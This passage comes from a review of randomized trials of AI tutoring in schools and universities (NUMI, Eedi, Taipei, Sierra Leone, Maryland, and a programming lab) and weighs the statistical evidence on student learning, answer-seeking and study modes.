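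The extra questions also seem to have been poor practice. Students got only about 1.2 of the additional 4.6 right, which suggests that many were stuck or guessing. Students who guess blindly rarely get three right answers in a row, but a student who half understands a method can do so by persisting.

The rule also left students less time for the second exercise. Of those under the rule, 56% reached it, compared with 78% of the others. The lost time could have hidden a benefit in the overall score, but it is unlikely to be the main reason no clear benefit appeared, because the rule also made no clear difference on the test question that matched the first exercise. Oreopoulos and colleagues add that some students may have understood the method during practice and forgotten it within a week, or may not have taken the test seriously.

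### Recovery after a mistake

The AI tutor slowed students down, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. With free progress, they attempted about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent 1.6 minutes longer on it. Under the mastery rule, they attempted nearly three fewer questions.

| After a mistake, under the mastery rule | Worked solution | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Next attempt correct | 32% | 40% |
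| Attempts needed to get one right | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Time needed to get one right | 5.3 min | 8.2 min |
| Later got three in a row right | 50% | 48% |

The first three differences are too large to be chance, but the walkthrough may not be their only cause. Students with AI made fewer mistakes. They got the first question right 47% of the time, against 41% for the others, before any walkthrough could have helped them. The students who made mistakes with AI may therefore have differed from those who made mistakes without it. Students who made many mistakes also count many times in the table. When the researchers counted only each student's first mistake, the tutor's advantage on the next attempt fell from 8.5 to 6.9 points.

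The researchers also tried to remove the effect of the "Help me get started" button. Among students who got the first question wrong, those with AI did 4.3 points better on the second, but the button could explain most of that. Among students who got the second question wrong, those with AI did 9.4 points better on the third. At least 5.9 points of that gain remained under pessimistic assumptions about the button, so the walkthroughs probably helped.

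These are practice results, measured while the tutor was still available. After their first mistake, students with AI were also 5 percentage points less likely to go on to get three in a row right (57% against 62%), perhaps because they ran out of time in the 50-minute lesson.

### The 3-point gain a week later

The most encouraging test result came from students under the mastery rule. On the question that matched the first exercise in the topic they had practised, 40.2% of those with AI were right, compared with 37.0% of those with worked solutions. The two groups scored the same on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, as we would expect if the tutor had caused the gain.

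The gain is 3.2 points, or about 0.07 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 6.5 points (p = 0.065). Oreopoulos and colleagues call it suggestive, but even that may overstate the evidence.

Liut, Oreopoulos and Sangu (2026), in *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice*, registered the trial's main outcome as the difference between practised and unpractised topics over all four questions, not the result on this single question. On that measure, AI improved results under the mastery rule by 1.3 points per question, with a margin of error of 3.3 points either way. They registered the trial on 9 April, after the test week had ended, which is a weaker safeguard against choosing favourable results than registering it in advance. They have a good reason to focus on the first exercise, though, because many students never reached the second.

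The gain also varies a lot between groups of students. Among the 70% who had earlier test scores on record, it was only 1.5 points. The researchers report a gain of 5.9 points on harder topics and none on easier ones. It is doubtful that this is because the tutor helps most when students are stuck, since students without AI scored higher on the topics labelled harder (44%) than on those labelled easier (30%).

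Students with both the tutor and the mastery rule also scored about the same on the practised topic as students with neither (39.2% and 39.0%). The benefit of combining the two features was statistically significant, but it arose because the groups with only one of them scored slightly lower. On this evidence, a school that already used worked solutions and let students move on freely would have little reason to add both features.

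But a single lesson left little room for any design to make a measurable difference, since practice itself raised scores by only about 5 points per question. The result justifies a longer trial, but it is not good evidence that the tutor improves learning. The tutor also did not clearly lower unaided scores, whereas the answer-giving assistant in Turkey did.

### A tutor after every first mistake: Eedi in the UK

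Help also began with a wrong answer in a smaller trial on Eedi, a British mathematics platform. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The platform divides mathematics into short units of multiple-choice questions. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, she received one of three kinds of help:

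- a hint written in advance for that particular mistake
- an online chat with a human tutor
- a chat in which LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it

The researchers randomly assigned each student to hints or chats, and the platform then randomly chose the kind of tutor for each chat.

| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
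|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| First question on the next topic right | 56% | 61% | 66% |

The first row is weak evidence of learning, because students answered the same question again immediately after getting help with it. The second row is a better measure, because students answered a new question without help. Those who had chatted with LearnLM did 10 points better than those who had read a hint, and the researchers put the probability of a real advantage above 99.9%. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

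The 10-point advantage is about three times NUMI's gain, but Eedi's comparison group got only a short hint, while NUMI's got a full worked solution. A short hint leaves more for a tutor to add. NUMI's students also took their test a week later, whereas Eedi measured how students did on the next topic in the sequence.

Human supervision probably mattered too. The tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged. When they stepped in, the most common reason (44% of edits) was to adjust the pace so students would not become exasperated. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to move on. One tutor said students often got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question". Khanmigo and NUMI had no person to notice this, so the Eedi result may not apply to an AI tutor working alone.

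### Choosing the next problem: Python in Taipei

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the chatbot the same but changed which problem students got next, improving what VanLehn calls the outer loop.

In a 2025 trial, 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course. Every student had the same chatbot, which was told not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Students had to solve each problem before they could continue, and the website disabled copying and pasting. Half the students worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels.

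The program built on Bayesian knowledge tracing, which in its standard form records only whether an answer is right or wrong. That works badly for programming, where almost everyone's first attempt fails, often because of a typing error. The program therefore also used a language model to judge how many serious attempts a student had made and what her conversations with the chatbot were like. Asking what a line of code did counted differently from writing "Please tell me the answer". If the program misjudged a student, she only got a problem that was somewhat too easy or too hard.

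Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken in person without AI. The researchers' analysis suggests the gain came from greater engagement with the practice, but this is less certain than the gain itself because they did not randomly assign engagement. According to The Hechinger Report, students new to Python benefited more than those with some experience, and students from less elite schools also appeared to gain more. All the students had volunteered for the course and could earn a government-endorsed certificate that counted in college applications.

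The trial shows that better use of an AI tutor's records can improve students' unaided results without the students having to ask for anything. It did not test whether the chatbot itself helped, because the comparison group had the same one. Students still had to start any conversation with the chatbot themselves.

### Lessons planned by teachers: Gemini in Sierra Leone

The largest effect came from a trial in which teachers decided when and how students used the AI. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026) studied 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, they randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini assistant that mostly responds with questions, in two of four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks.

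Each of these lessons had four parts:

1. The teacher introduced the goal and checked what students already knew.
2. Students worked with Gemini in pairs, starting from a prompt the teacher had written. One typed while the other took notes and helped to think through the questions.
3. The class discussed what the pairs had learned.
4. The teacher summed up the main points.

The comparison classes had ordinary mathematics lessons. Teachers in both groups had received the same training in using Gemini, and many taught classes in both, so a difference in training can't explain the result.

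Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a test that an outside organisation wrote and ran. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, because the researchers randomized only 48 classes. Most students (69%) completed at least the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for. Students using Khanmigo, by contrast, had to decide for themselves whether to write to the tutor.

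Stronger students gained the most. According to the researchers' model, a student who started one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The researchers suspect that motivation and difficulty with reading or using computers held weaker students back. But students with lower initial reading scores did not clearly gain less, so the data give little support to the reading explanation.

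The results also differed by grade, with a gain of about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and a loss of 0.08 SD in grade 7, according to an appendix table. The trial included only 16 grade 7 classes, so the loss may be due to chance, but the average of 0.26 SD describes neither grade well. The trial therefore gives schools little basis for assuming that younger students would benefit equally.

Few students tried to get answers for long. In the first week, conversations aimed mainly at getting a solution made up 25% of all messages. By the third week the share had fallen to 3%, and it was 5% over the whole trial. One of Google's own models classified the conversations, so the exact shares are uncertain, but such a large fall is probably real. Students may have learned that Gemini rarely gave solutions. They also shared a screen with a classmate while a teacher walked around the room, which would discourage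 gaming with any software.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from Gemini, because students in the Gemini classes also worked in pairs, used computers or tablets, and had carefully structured lessons. Teachers said in focus groups that Gemini helped them find new ways to explain topics, so some of the benefit may have reached students through the teacher. The researchers also describe the teachers' work as essential to the result. A comparison group with the same lesson structure and paper worksheets would have shown how much the AI added.

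### Prediction 5

Prediction 5 was that students would learn more from help when it follows an attempt and when they need to understand the material to make progress. The table shows why these four trials test this prediction less directly than they seem to.

| Trial | What started the help | Comparison group | Effect on later unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUMI | A wrong answer, or a click on a button | Same website with worked solutions | No clear effect on the main measure |
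| Eedi | A wrong answer | Hints written in advance, or a human tutor | 10 points above hints; 5.5 above human tutors, less certain |
| Taipei | The program chose the next problem; students asked the chatbot for help | Same chatbot, fixed order of problems | 0.15 SD |
| Sierra Leone | The teacher's lesson plan | Ordinary lessons from teachers with the same training | 0.26 SD |

None of the trials varied whether help came before or after an attempt. In NUMI and Eedi, students in every group got help after a mistake, and only the kind of help differed. NUMI's AI group could also get more help before trying than its comparison group. The first half of the prediction therefore still rests mainly on older evidence, such as the study in which physics students learned from hints after seeing an error.

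NUMI tested a version of the second half, and the result counts against it. Students who could look at a worked solution and move on did as well a week later as those who had to get three questions in a row right. But a streak of three is a poor check on understanding. Requiring students to explain a mistake, or to solve a new problem several days later, might work better, and Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest testing both.

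The prediction about combining the two conditions remains unproven because the best evidence for it, NUMI's 3-point gain, is too uncertain. The four trials give stronger support to the conclusion that an AI tutor doesn't have to depend on students asking for help. Starting help automatically solved the problem of low use in NUMI, and a teacher's lesson plan solved it in Sierra Leone.

*AI Tutoring After Mistakes* (Oreopoulos, 2026) describes a longer NUMI trial due to run in the 2027–28 school year. About 2,000 students in the same district will get either an AI walkthrough or a worked solution after each mistake, with no help before an attempt. They will answer about 24 unaided questions three to five school weeks after practising, so the results should be far more precise than those from a single question. The trial should have at least an 82% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.2 points.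 Because both groups will follow the same mastery rule and get help at the same moment, the trial will test whether a conversation teaches more than a worked solution, but it won't test prediction 5.

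## A tutor added to university courses: the Maryland trial

The University of Maryland added a chatbot to some course websites and let students decide whether to use it. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers planned how each lesson would use the AI. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, wanted evidence before offering the chatbot to all 40,000 students.

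*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomized trial that followed in the autumn of 2025. (This is neither of the Liu teams from earlier sections.) The trial covered 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates, in courses from science and mathematics to the humanities and education.

The instructors had volunteered. The researchers grouped those who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose within each group who would get the assistant. Fifteen got it and fifteen taught as usual. The research team included Rice and staff from the IT division that built the assistant, so the team had no obvious reason to look for harm.

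### An assistant that few students opened

The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and searched the course materials for relevant passages before replying. Instructors chose which materials it could search and could set it to one of two modes. In direct instruction mode it answered the question straight away, and in tutoring mode it guided the student towards the answer.

Direct instruction was the default, and few instructors changed it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the paper's statement that only two instructors ended the term in tutoring mode, which leaves 13 in direct instruction.

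Only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. So roughly 9% of students with access used it more than once. Most of the use came from one or two science and mathematics courses, around exam dates.

Khan Academy reports about the same share for Khanmigo, which withholds answers. Maryland's assistant usually gave them, so a refusal to answer can't be the main reason students there ignored it. Many may have preferred a chatbot they already used.

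### Lower grades and less activity on the course website

The table compares students whose instructors had the assistant with students whose instructors did not. The first column of results gives a closer comparison because it covers only groups of instructors who taught the same course.

| Outcome | Sections of the same course | Full sample |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD | −0.29 SD (p < 0.10) |
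| Course pages viewed | −0.37 SD | Similar |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 SD | Similar |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 SD | Similar |

Participation means discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average student's grade from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, and a fall of 0.90 would move the student's participation from the 50th to about the 18th. Homework scores were unchanged or lower.

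The full-sample grade estimate comes from a later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues. The estimate in the October version was 0.27 SD.

First-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, lost more than twice as much in final grades as other students. A real gap of that size would matter, but the researchers found little other evidence that the effects differed between groups of students, and one large gap can easily appear by chance when a team compares many groups.

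### What students asked for

The researchers sorted 3,460 requests to the assistant into five categories by purpose. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a critical blog post, lists all five.

| Purpose of the request | Share |
|---|---|
| Information, explanations or solutions | 73.8% |
| Practice and test preparation | 11.3% |
| Finding things in the course, deadlines and similar matters | 7.6% |
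| Other or unclear | 6.6% |
| Feedback on the student's own work | 0.7% |

The first category is too broad to be evidence that students used the assistant as an answer machine, though the blog post treats it that way. It covers both a student who asks what a standard error is because she got lost in the lecture and a student who pastes in question 3 and wants the solution. The first request is instrumental, and the second is probably executive.

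Whether a request counts as hint abuse also depends on what the student does before and after it. Unlike a tutoring system's log, the Maryland categories don't show whether the student had tried the problem or how long she spent on the reply. Liu and colleagues say the categories are not direct evidence that students handed their thinking over to the assistant.

Only 0.7% of requests, about 24, were for feedback. This is weak evidence about whether students tried to learn from their mistakes, because an assistant's design affects what students type. In direct instruction, the assistant had no particular reason to ask for an attempt, and a student could try a problem on paper without mentioning it. In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor checked students' work, and their first message to it was often an answer.

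### Displacement of other study

Liu and colleagues suggested in October that the assistant might displace other ways of learning. A student may ask it about a chapter instead of reading the chapter, or ask it to explain a lecture instead of asking her instructor or classmates.

Chatting with an assistant can teach a student something and still leave her worse off if it replaces exercises that would have taught her more. Suppose an hour of chat adds 1 point to her exam mark and an hour of exercises adds 3. If she replaces two hours of exercises with chat, she gains 2 points but gives up 6. Someone reading only her chat logs would see two useful hours and miss the larger gain she gave up.

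Some displacement is harmless or even the purpose of the tool. The University of Maryland's *AI Pilot Research Study*, a notice to recruit instructors, lists fewer repetitive questions in office hours as a benefit. Students also miss little statistics learning when they ask the assistant for a deadline instead of searching the course page. But asking the assistant a question can't replace a quiz or an assignment, so the fall in participation is harder to explain this way.

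The most direct evidence comes from a survey. In classes with the assistant, students who used it were more likely than non-users to report asking the instructor fewer questions about course content and sending fewer emails. But students chose whether to use it, so this is only a correlation. An instructor who gets fewer questions may also know less about what the class finds difficult, though she could learn some of this from the chat logs.

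Research on hints did not measure displacement. The logs recorded what students did inside the software, and observers watched lessons in which the tutor was the assigned task. Students could chat or read a magazine, but they weren't choosing between the hint button and a professor's office hours. None of the six predictions covers displacement, which limits how well the older work applies to assistants that students use on their own time.

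Outside Maryland, there is little evidence for displacement. *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (2026) studied two large online courses. In one, learners who did not use AI completed an average of 2.09 optional exercises, compared with 0.96 for those who did, but the two groups' weekly test scores were almost the same. The other course showed no clear difference in exercises or scores. More diligent learners may both do extra exercises and avoid AI, so the gap in the first course doesn't show that AI replaced the exercises.

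Better evidence comes from an experiment by Fischer and colleagues, and it points the other way. An AI tutor raised students' test scores by 0.23 SD without reducing their effort on the textbook. Students who could use the tutor throughout also did better than those who first had to read on their own. However, the students were paid for good exam results and had only one study period.

### Can 15% of students account for the loss?

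Bartanen, an education professor, argues that an assistant with so few users should have had almost no effect on average grades. He considers the large negative estimates implausible and thinks readers could reasonably dismiss them for that reason alone. He adds that most of the use was not tutoring in the ordinary sense.

His argument is easy to check by dividing each effect of assignment by the share of students who used the tutor. This gives the loss per user, assuming that assignment affected only those students.

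| Outcome | Average effect | Loss per user if 15% used it | Loss per user if 50% used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final grade, full sample | −0.29 SD | 1.9 SD | 0.6 SD |
| Final grade, same course | −0.37 SD | 2.5 SD | 0.7 SD |
| Participation, same course | −0.90 SD | 6.0 SD | 1.8 SD |

A loss of 2.5 SD would move an average student to the bottom 1% of her class, and a loss of 6 SD is absurd. The last column allows for heavier use in the same-course sections, but the participation figure would not be believable even if half the class used the assistant. Most users had only one session or a handful.

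The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, supports the same conclusion. It reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the tool and never used it. Students' conversations with the assistant were therefore not the main cause of the lower grades, which also rules out displacement (chats replacing study) as the main explanation.

Bartanen accepts that assignment to the assistant could have done harm indirectly, and notes that the researchers point to the wider use of AI at the university. Perhaps an official chatbot made AI seem more acceptable, so students in those classes used ChatGPT more often. But students in Turkey and China who got answers from AI scored higher on practice or homework. Homework scores did not rise in Maryland, which makes this explanation less likely.

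The harm could also have come through the instructors. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a randomized trial in which students felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI teaching assistant. Students of the weaker teachers also scored lower on standardized final exams. A Maryland instructor might have posted fewer reminders or put less effort into discussions because the assistant could answer questions. This would explain why non-users were affected. But the teachers in the other trial had a tool for their own work, and nothing shows that Maryland's instructors changed how they taught.

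### Thirty instructors and their own grades

Chance is a more ordinary explanation. The researchers randomly assigned instructors, not students, so for many purposes the trial has a sample of 30. Instructors of the same course can differ in how strictly they grade, how well they teach and how much they use the course website.

Suppose instructors' average grades would vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 student SDs even if their students were equally good. The difference between two random groups of 15 instructors would then have a standard error of about 0.15 SD (0.4 × √(2/15)). Even if the assistant had no effect, about one such trial in twenty would find a gap of at least 0.3 SD in either direction.

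The 0.4 is invented, but it gives a result close to the uncertainty the researchers report. If all 2,379 students had counted as independent, an effect of 0.29 SD would have been about seven standard errors from zero. The reported effect missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to a loss of about 0.6 SD. According to the researchers, the same-course estimate is firmer, but it is based on fewer instructors, and standard methods tend to understate uncertainty when there are so few.

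Some instructors may also have dropped out. EDUCAUSE's description of a conference session about the project, *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, mentions over 40 instructors and 3,000 students. These larger figures may have been a plan or an early count. But if instructors left after learning which group they were in, the remaining groups might no longer be alike.

Final grades are also a problem because instructors set them. Two sections of one course can have different exams and late-work rules, and can weight participation differently. An instructor who grades on a curve may give the same average no matter how much the class has learned. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects, but not these differences in grading.

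Grades don't measure only unaided work either, since they usually include homework. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) found no robust change in final grades after ChatGPT's release in the courses where students could most easily use it. It cites two other studies, from Israel and Texas, that found grades rose in such courses.

The fall in participation provides little independent support for the fall in grades. A class whose instructor runs weekly online quizzes will have more page views, active days and recorded activities than one whose instructor gives quizzes on paper. If quizzes and discussion posts count towards the grade, this difference between instructors could affect every row of the results.

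Bartanen's objection to the headline is therefore sound. The estimates are too large for the assistant's use to explain, and differences between instructors could account for much of them. The trial is poor evidence that using the assistant lowered anyone's grade, though it doesn't show that the assistant was harmless. The later version of the paper is more careful on this point and says that an AI tutor may "reduce" engagement, where the October version had "displace".

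### Instructors who designed their own assistants

A larger university trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, gave the instructors technical help, and randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term.

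The tools the instructors built included practice tutors, coaches that asked Socratic questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most of these tools made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting the answer. Learning rose by 0.26 standard deviations when classes were weighted equally and by 0.32 when students were weighted equally.

This trial avoided two weaknesses of the Maryland trial. It measured students' performance on an exam they took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. The researchers also compared each class's scores with those from earlier terms, and excluded classes where the instructor or the exams had changed, so a consistently strict grader would not distort the result.

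They found no clear change in engagement. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.35 SD to a rise of 0.20 SD, so it includes some displacement but excludes a fall as large as Maryland's. The measures varied, though, and included attendance in some classes and homework in others. One instructor did notice fewer emails and office-hour visits.

The class-level estimate of the learning gain is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.51 SD. Instructors who spent a term designing new practice material may also have improved their courses in ways that did not depend on AI. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' control over the design, but Maryland's instructors also had some control and mostly kept the default settings. The results may differ because of how much work the instructors put in and whether the assistant became part of the course.

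Making an assistant available seems to achieve little on its own. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a tutor that, like Maryland's, drew on course materials. It found no significant difference in academic performance in an introductory marketing course. Maryland's result is more consistent with that finding than with a large loss, and it gives universities no reason to expect higher grades from adding a chatbot to the course website. Maryland's result provides almost no evidence about tutoring mode, because only two instructors were using it at the end of the term.

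The Maryland trial may still produce more useful results. According to the University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*, the researchers planned to track students' later performance and whether they stayed in their majors. Other instructors will grade most of the students' later courses, so a loss that persisted there would be much harder to attribute to strict grading in autumn 2025.

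## Programming assistants with optional limits, and what chat logs show

Maryland's instructors could choose whether their course assistant gave answers or guided students towards them. In a large programming course in Australasia, students made that choice themselves for each problem. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot they built to explain ideas without writing or correcting code. They then added a "See Solution" button that lifted this limit.

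In the autumn of 2024, 885 students used the chatbot in a weekly lab with three short problems in the language C:

1. Write a function that checks whether a number is prime.
2. Fix a function that should detect repeated values in a list.
3. Fix a function that adds up the values around one cell of a grid but fails at the grid's edge.

The button appeared after a student sent the chatbot a message. Students knew they were allowed to use it, and the three problems together counted for only 0.1% of the course mark.

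### Who clicked, and when

Half the students never clicked. The exam marks in the table are averages over three supervised exams on paper.

| Problems on which the student clicked | Students | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 445 (50%) | 73 |
| One | 160 (18%) | 72 |
| Two | 158 (18%) | 73 |
| All three | 122 (14%) | 66 |

Students clicked much less on the second problem (17%) than on the first (39%) or third (38%). If every student had been equally likely to click on a given problem and had decided independently each time, about 2.5% would have clicked on all three and 31% on none. The actual figures were 14% and 50%, so clicking was partly a habit of certain students. At least 122 of the 150 students who clicked on the second problem clicked on all three. The other students who clicked did so on only one or two problems, mostly the first and third.

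The lab's design partly explains the 39% on the first problem. The instructions told students to start by asking the chatbot to write the function, which it would refuse to do. The chatbot also didn't have the text of the problem, but the solution button sent that text to the model, so students who wanted help specific to the problem had to describe it themselves or click the button. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have frustrated students into clicking. On the other hand, the logs miss anyone who got the solution from ChatGPT in another window.

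About half the students clicked regardless of which day they started, except for those who started on the first day, of whom 35% clicked. The weakest quarter of the class made 52% of their clicks on the last day, compared with 8% for the strongest quarter. But the weakest quarter also made 52% of their code submissions that day, so they clicked late because they worked late. The researchers counted clicks by day and did not report whether students had tried a problem before clicking, which would have helped distinguish copying from checking.

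Students gave their reasons in 839 written answers. Some were stuck and worked backwards from the solution, some compared it with code they had already finished, and others were short of time or curious. One wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy". Some who had not clicked the button felt that using it was cheating, even though the course allowed it.

One tiny lab can't have caused the 7-point gap in exam marks between students who always clicked and those who never did. Students who needed every solution were probably weaker already, and the average includes two midterms, which some or all students may have taken before this lab in week nine. The study measures behaviour, and the exam marks only help describe which students clicked.

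Contractor and Reyes review a programming trial that did measure learning. Students with AI did far better during training than those without it (1.67 SD), but the two groups scored about the same on an unaided test immediately afterwards (61.3% with AI against 62.9% without). A week later the AI group was 0.41 SD ahead on a test of modifying code, though the evidence for this was marginal. So access to AI doesn't necessarily lower unaided scores in programming, although the professional developers who learned Trio with an assistant did worse on their quiz. Neither experiment tested a solution button.

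Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an assistant could release the solution only after a student has been stuck for a long time. This would stop students from clicking for the solution straight away, but the program would need to detect whether they were working or just waiting. With a timer alone, students could simply wait for the solution, as they could with the delayed hints in older tutors.

### Study modes that students can switch off

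The large AI companies also let students choose between guidance and answers, but their ordinary chatbots give answers by default, while the assistant in the lab gave guidance by default.

ChatGPT has had such an option since July 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced step-by-step guidance "instead of quick answers". According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, the mode works on every plan and with every model. It may ask students what they already know or which step they would try next, explain an idea in layers, or quiz them. It can still give a direct answer. Students can leave the mode on the web by placing the cursor beside the word "Study" in the message box and pressing Backspace.

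OpenAI now lets some adults require study mode. Parents with a linked teenager's account can set "study hours", during which new chats start in study mode, and some universities and schools can require it in their ChatGPT workspaces. Study hours don't cover existing chats, so a teenager can return to an ordinary chat opened earlier. Neither setting covers custom chatbots or Projects, which are separate areas of ChatGPT.

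Gemini's equivalent is Guided Learning, which students start by clicking a button and entering a question or topic, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* describes a learning mode for Claude that asks questions to help students find answers themselves. Anthropic first offered it to universities in April 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features*, and opened it to everyone that August. At that time, users chose it from a menu of styles and could turn it off at any point, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Anthropic also gave Claude Code, its programming tool, a mode in which it explains its decisions as it works.

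The Sierra Leone trial found that students learned more in lessons with Guided Learning, but teachers planned and supervised those lessons. A student alone at home can leave the mode without anyone noticing, so the trial is stronger evidence for lessons built around Guided Learning than for giving students the option to use it.

The share of students who kept the limit in the programming lab is probably also too high an estimate of how many would use a study mode. The limit was on by default in the lab, whereas most users of a commercial chatbot have to turn it on. At Maryland, where instructors could choose, few changed the default setting of direct answers.

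### Students who would change models

Some students say they would go elsewhere. For *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 computer science students and reviewed 50 of their chat logs with them. The students marked which parts of the replies they had copied and which they had used to help them think.

Six of the 16 students said they would stop using a model that refused certain tasks. Three said they would switch to another model if theirs refused to write an essay, two if it refused to answer quiz questions, and three said they would abandon a model that would not write code for their projects. Two students gave this response for more than one kind of task.

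The same students often wanted different help at different times. Of the five who used AI to solve quizzes, four admitted copying answers when a deadline was close. When they had enough time, all five preferred to understand the method, partly because they would face closed-book exams. Three students who planned their essays before asking for a draft were open to guidance on writing, although one wanted it only for important work such as publications.

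These volunteers were describing in interviews what they intended to do, and no model had refused them anything. In the Turkish trial, students could not choose their assistant, and they used the one that withheld answers more. Lin and colleagues consider the real-world effect of study mode uncertain because students can switch back to the standard mode. Their interviews suggest that deadlines and exams will affect how often students switch.

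### Judging students by what they type

If students can leave a limited assistant, a teacher might prefer to give them an open one and look for misuse in the logs. Older gaming detectors used the timing of clicks and the pattern of errors. Chat logs are mainly text, which three studies from 2026 classified with language models: the study by Kobler and colleagues; *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work*, by Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki; and *TutorTrace*, by Barron, Tang and colleagues. All three measured behaviour, and none tested what students had learned.

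| Study | Data | What the language model judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobler and colleagues | 500 conversations, 12,650 messages | Whether students explored ideas or sought answers, accepted guidance, or were working on an assignment | Correlations of 0.72, 0.67 and 0.31 |
| Abrar and colleagues | 16,851 replies to 203 students | The help a student wanted, the style of the reply and her next message | 82% (kappa 0.74) |
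| Barron and colleagues | 1,386 exchanges with a tutor; 480 students, not all of whom used it | Whether a request was "guided" or "dependent" | Kappa of 0.69 and 0.71 with two raters |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. By the usual standards for such work, these models did reasonably well except at recognising assignments.

On one medical sciences tool, the computer methods flagged 72% of conversations as related to assignments, while human raters judged only 7% to be. Even if the methods caught every true case, about nine in ten of their flags were false. The tool gave students past exam questions to practise on, so honest practice looked like homework. Kobler and colleagues conclude that these false alarms may make automatic checks practically useless for policing academic honesty.

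The models agreed more closely with human raters when they judged one exchange at a time. The correlation on whether students were exploring or seeking answers fell from 0.72 to 0.47 when GPT-5 read the whole conversation at once. A student may explore an idea for ten minutes and then demand the answer, and a single score for the conversation doesn't show that change.

Using the better method, the researchers classed 92% of conversations with an unrestricted chatbot as answer-seeking, compared with 66.5% of those with chatbots designed to guide students. They attribute much of the difference to how the courses used the chatbots. All the conversations with the unrestricted chatbot came from one computer science course, the only course in the study that built AI into its weekly assignments, so the effect of the limits can't be separated from that of the course.

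A more informative comparison comes from one biochemistry course, where an earlier chatbot asked questions but gave answers when students pressed it, and a later one kept asking guiding questions until students showed understanding. The resistance score, which rises when students ignore guidance or demand the answer, averaged 0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.33 with the second. Conversations also grew longer, from 9 messages to 14.5. The stricter questioning may have caused more resistance, but students also used the second chatbot nearer the end of the semester, when they were under more pressure.

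Two of the paper's other statements are easy to misread. Its abstract says that students often ask for solutions to assignment questions word for word when a course builds AI into its structure. Yet human raters found no dependence on assignment text in 81% of the conversations they checked across all the courses, and the researchers infer that students rarely pasted it in. The paper also reports that students ignored guidance 49% of the time and directly requested the answer 18% of the time. These are probably shares of the cases in which students resisted, because if they were shares of all the guidance offered, the average resistance score would be at least 0.43, and it was about 0.23.

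### Which replies keep students working

Abrar and colleagues studied what students did after each style of reply. They used StudyChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Kobler's team had taken its unrestricted conversations from the same collection.

The student's next message counted as productive if she continued the task, asked a meaningful follow-up question, applied the reply or asked for a check. It counted as unresolved if she was still confused or repeated the request.

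| Style of the chatbot's reply | Next message productive | Problem unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the student's work | 82% | 1% |
| Explains, then answers | 80% | 3% |
| Writes code | 78% | 5% |
| Sets out steps | 78% | 3% |
| Gives a hint | 77% | 6% |
| Diagnoses an error | 75% | 12% |
| Answers directly, with little explanation | 63% | 9% |

Students were least likely to send a productive message after a direct answer, but overall the style of a reply explained less than 1% of the variation in what followed. The differences may also partly reflect the students' situations, because students ask for different things and a chatbot diagnoses errors mainly for students who are already in trouble. Among students who seemed very confused while debugging, 15% were still stuck after a direct answer, compared with 8% after other replies.

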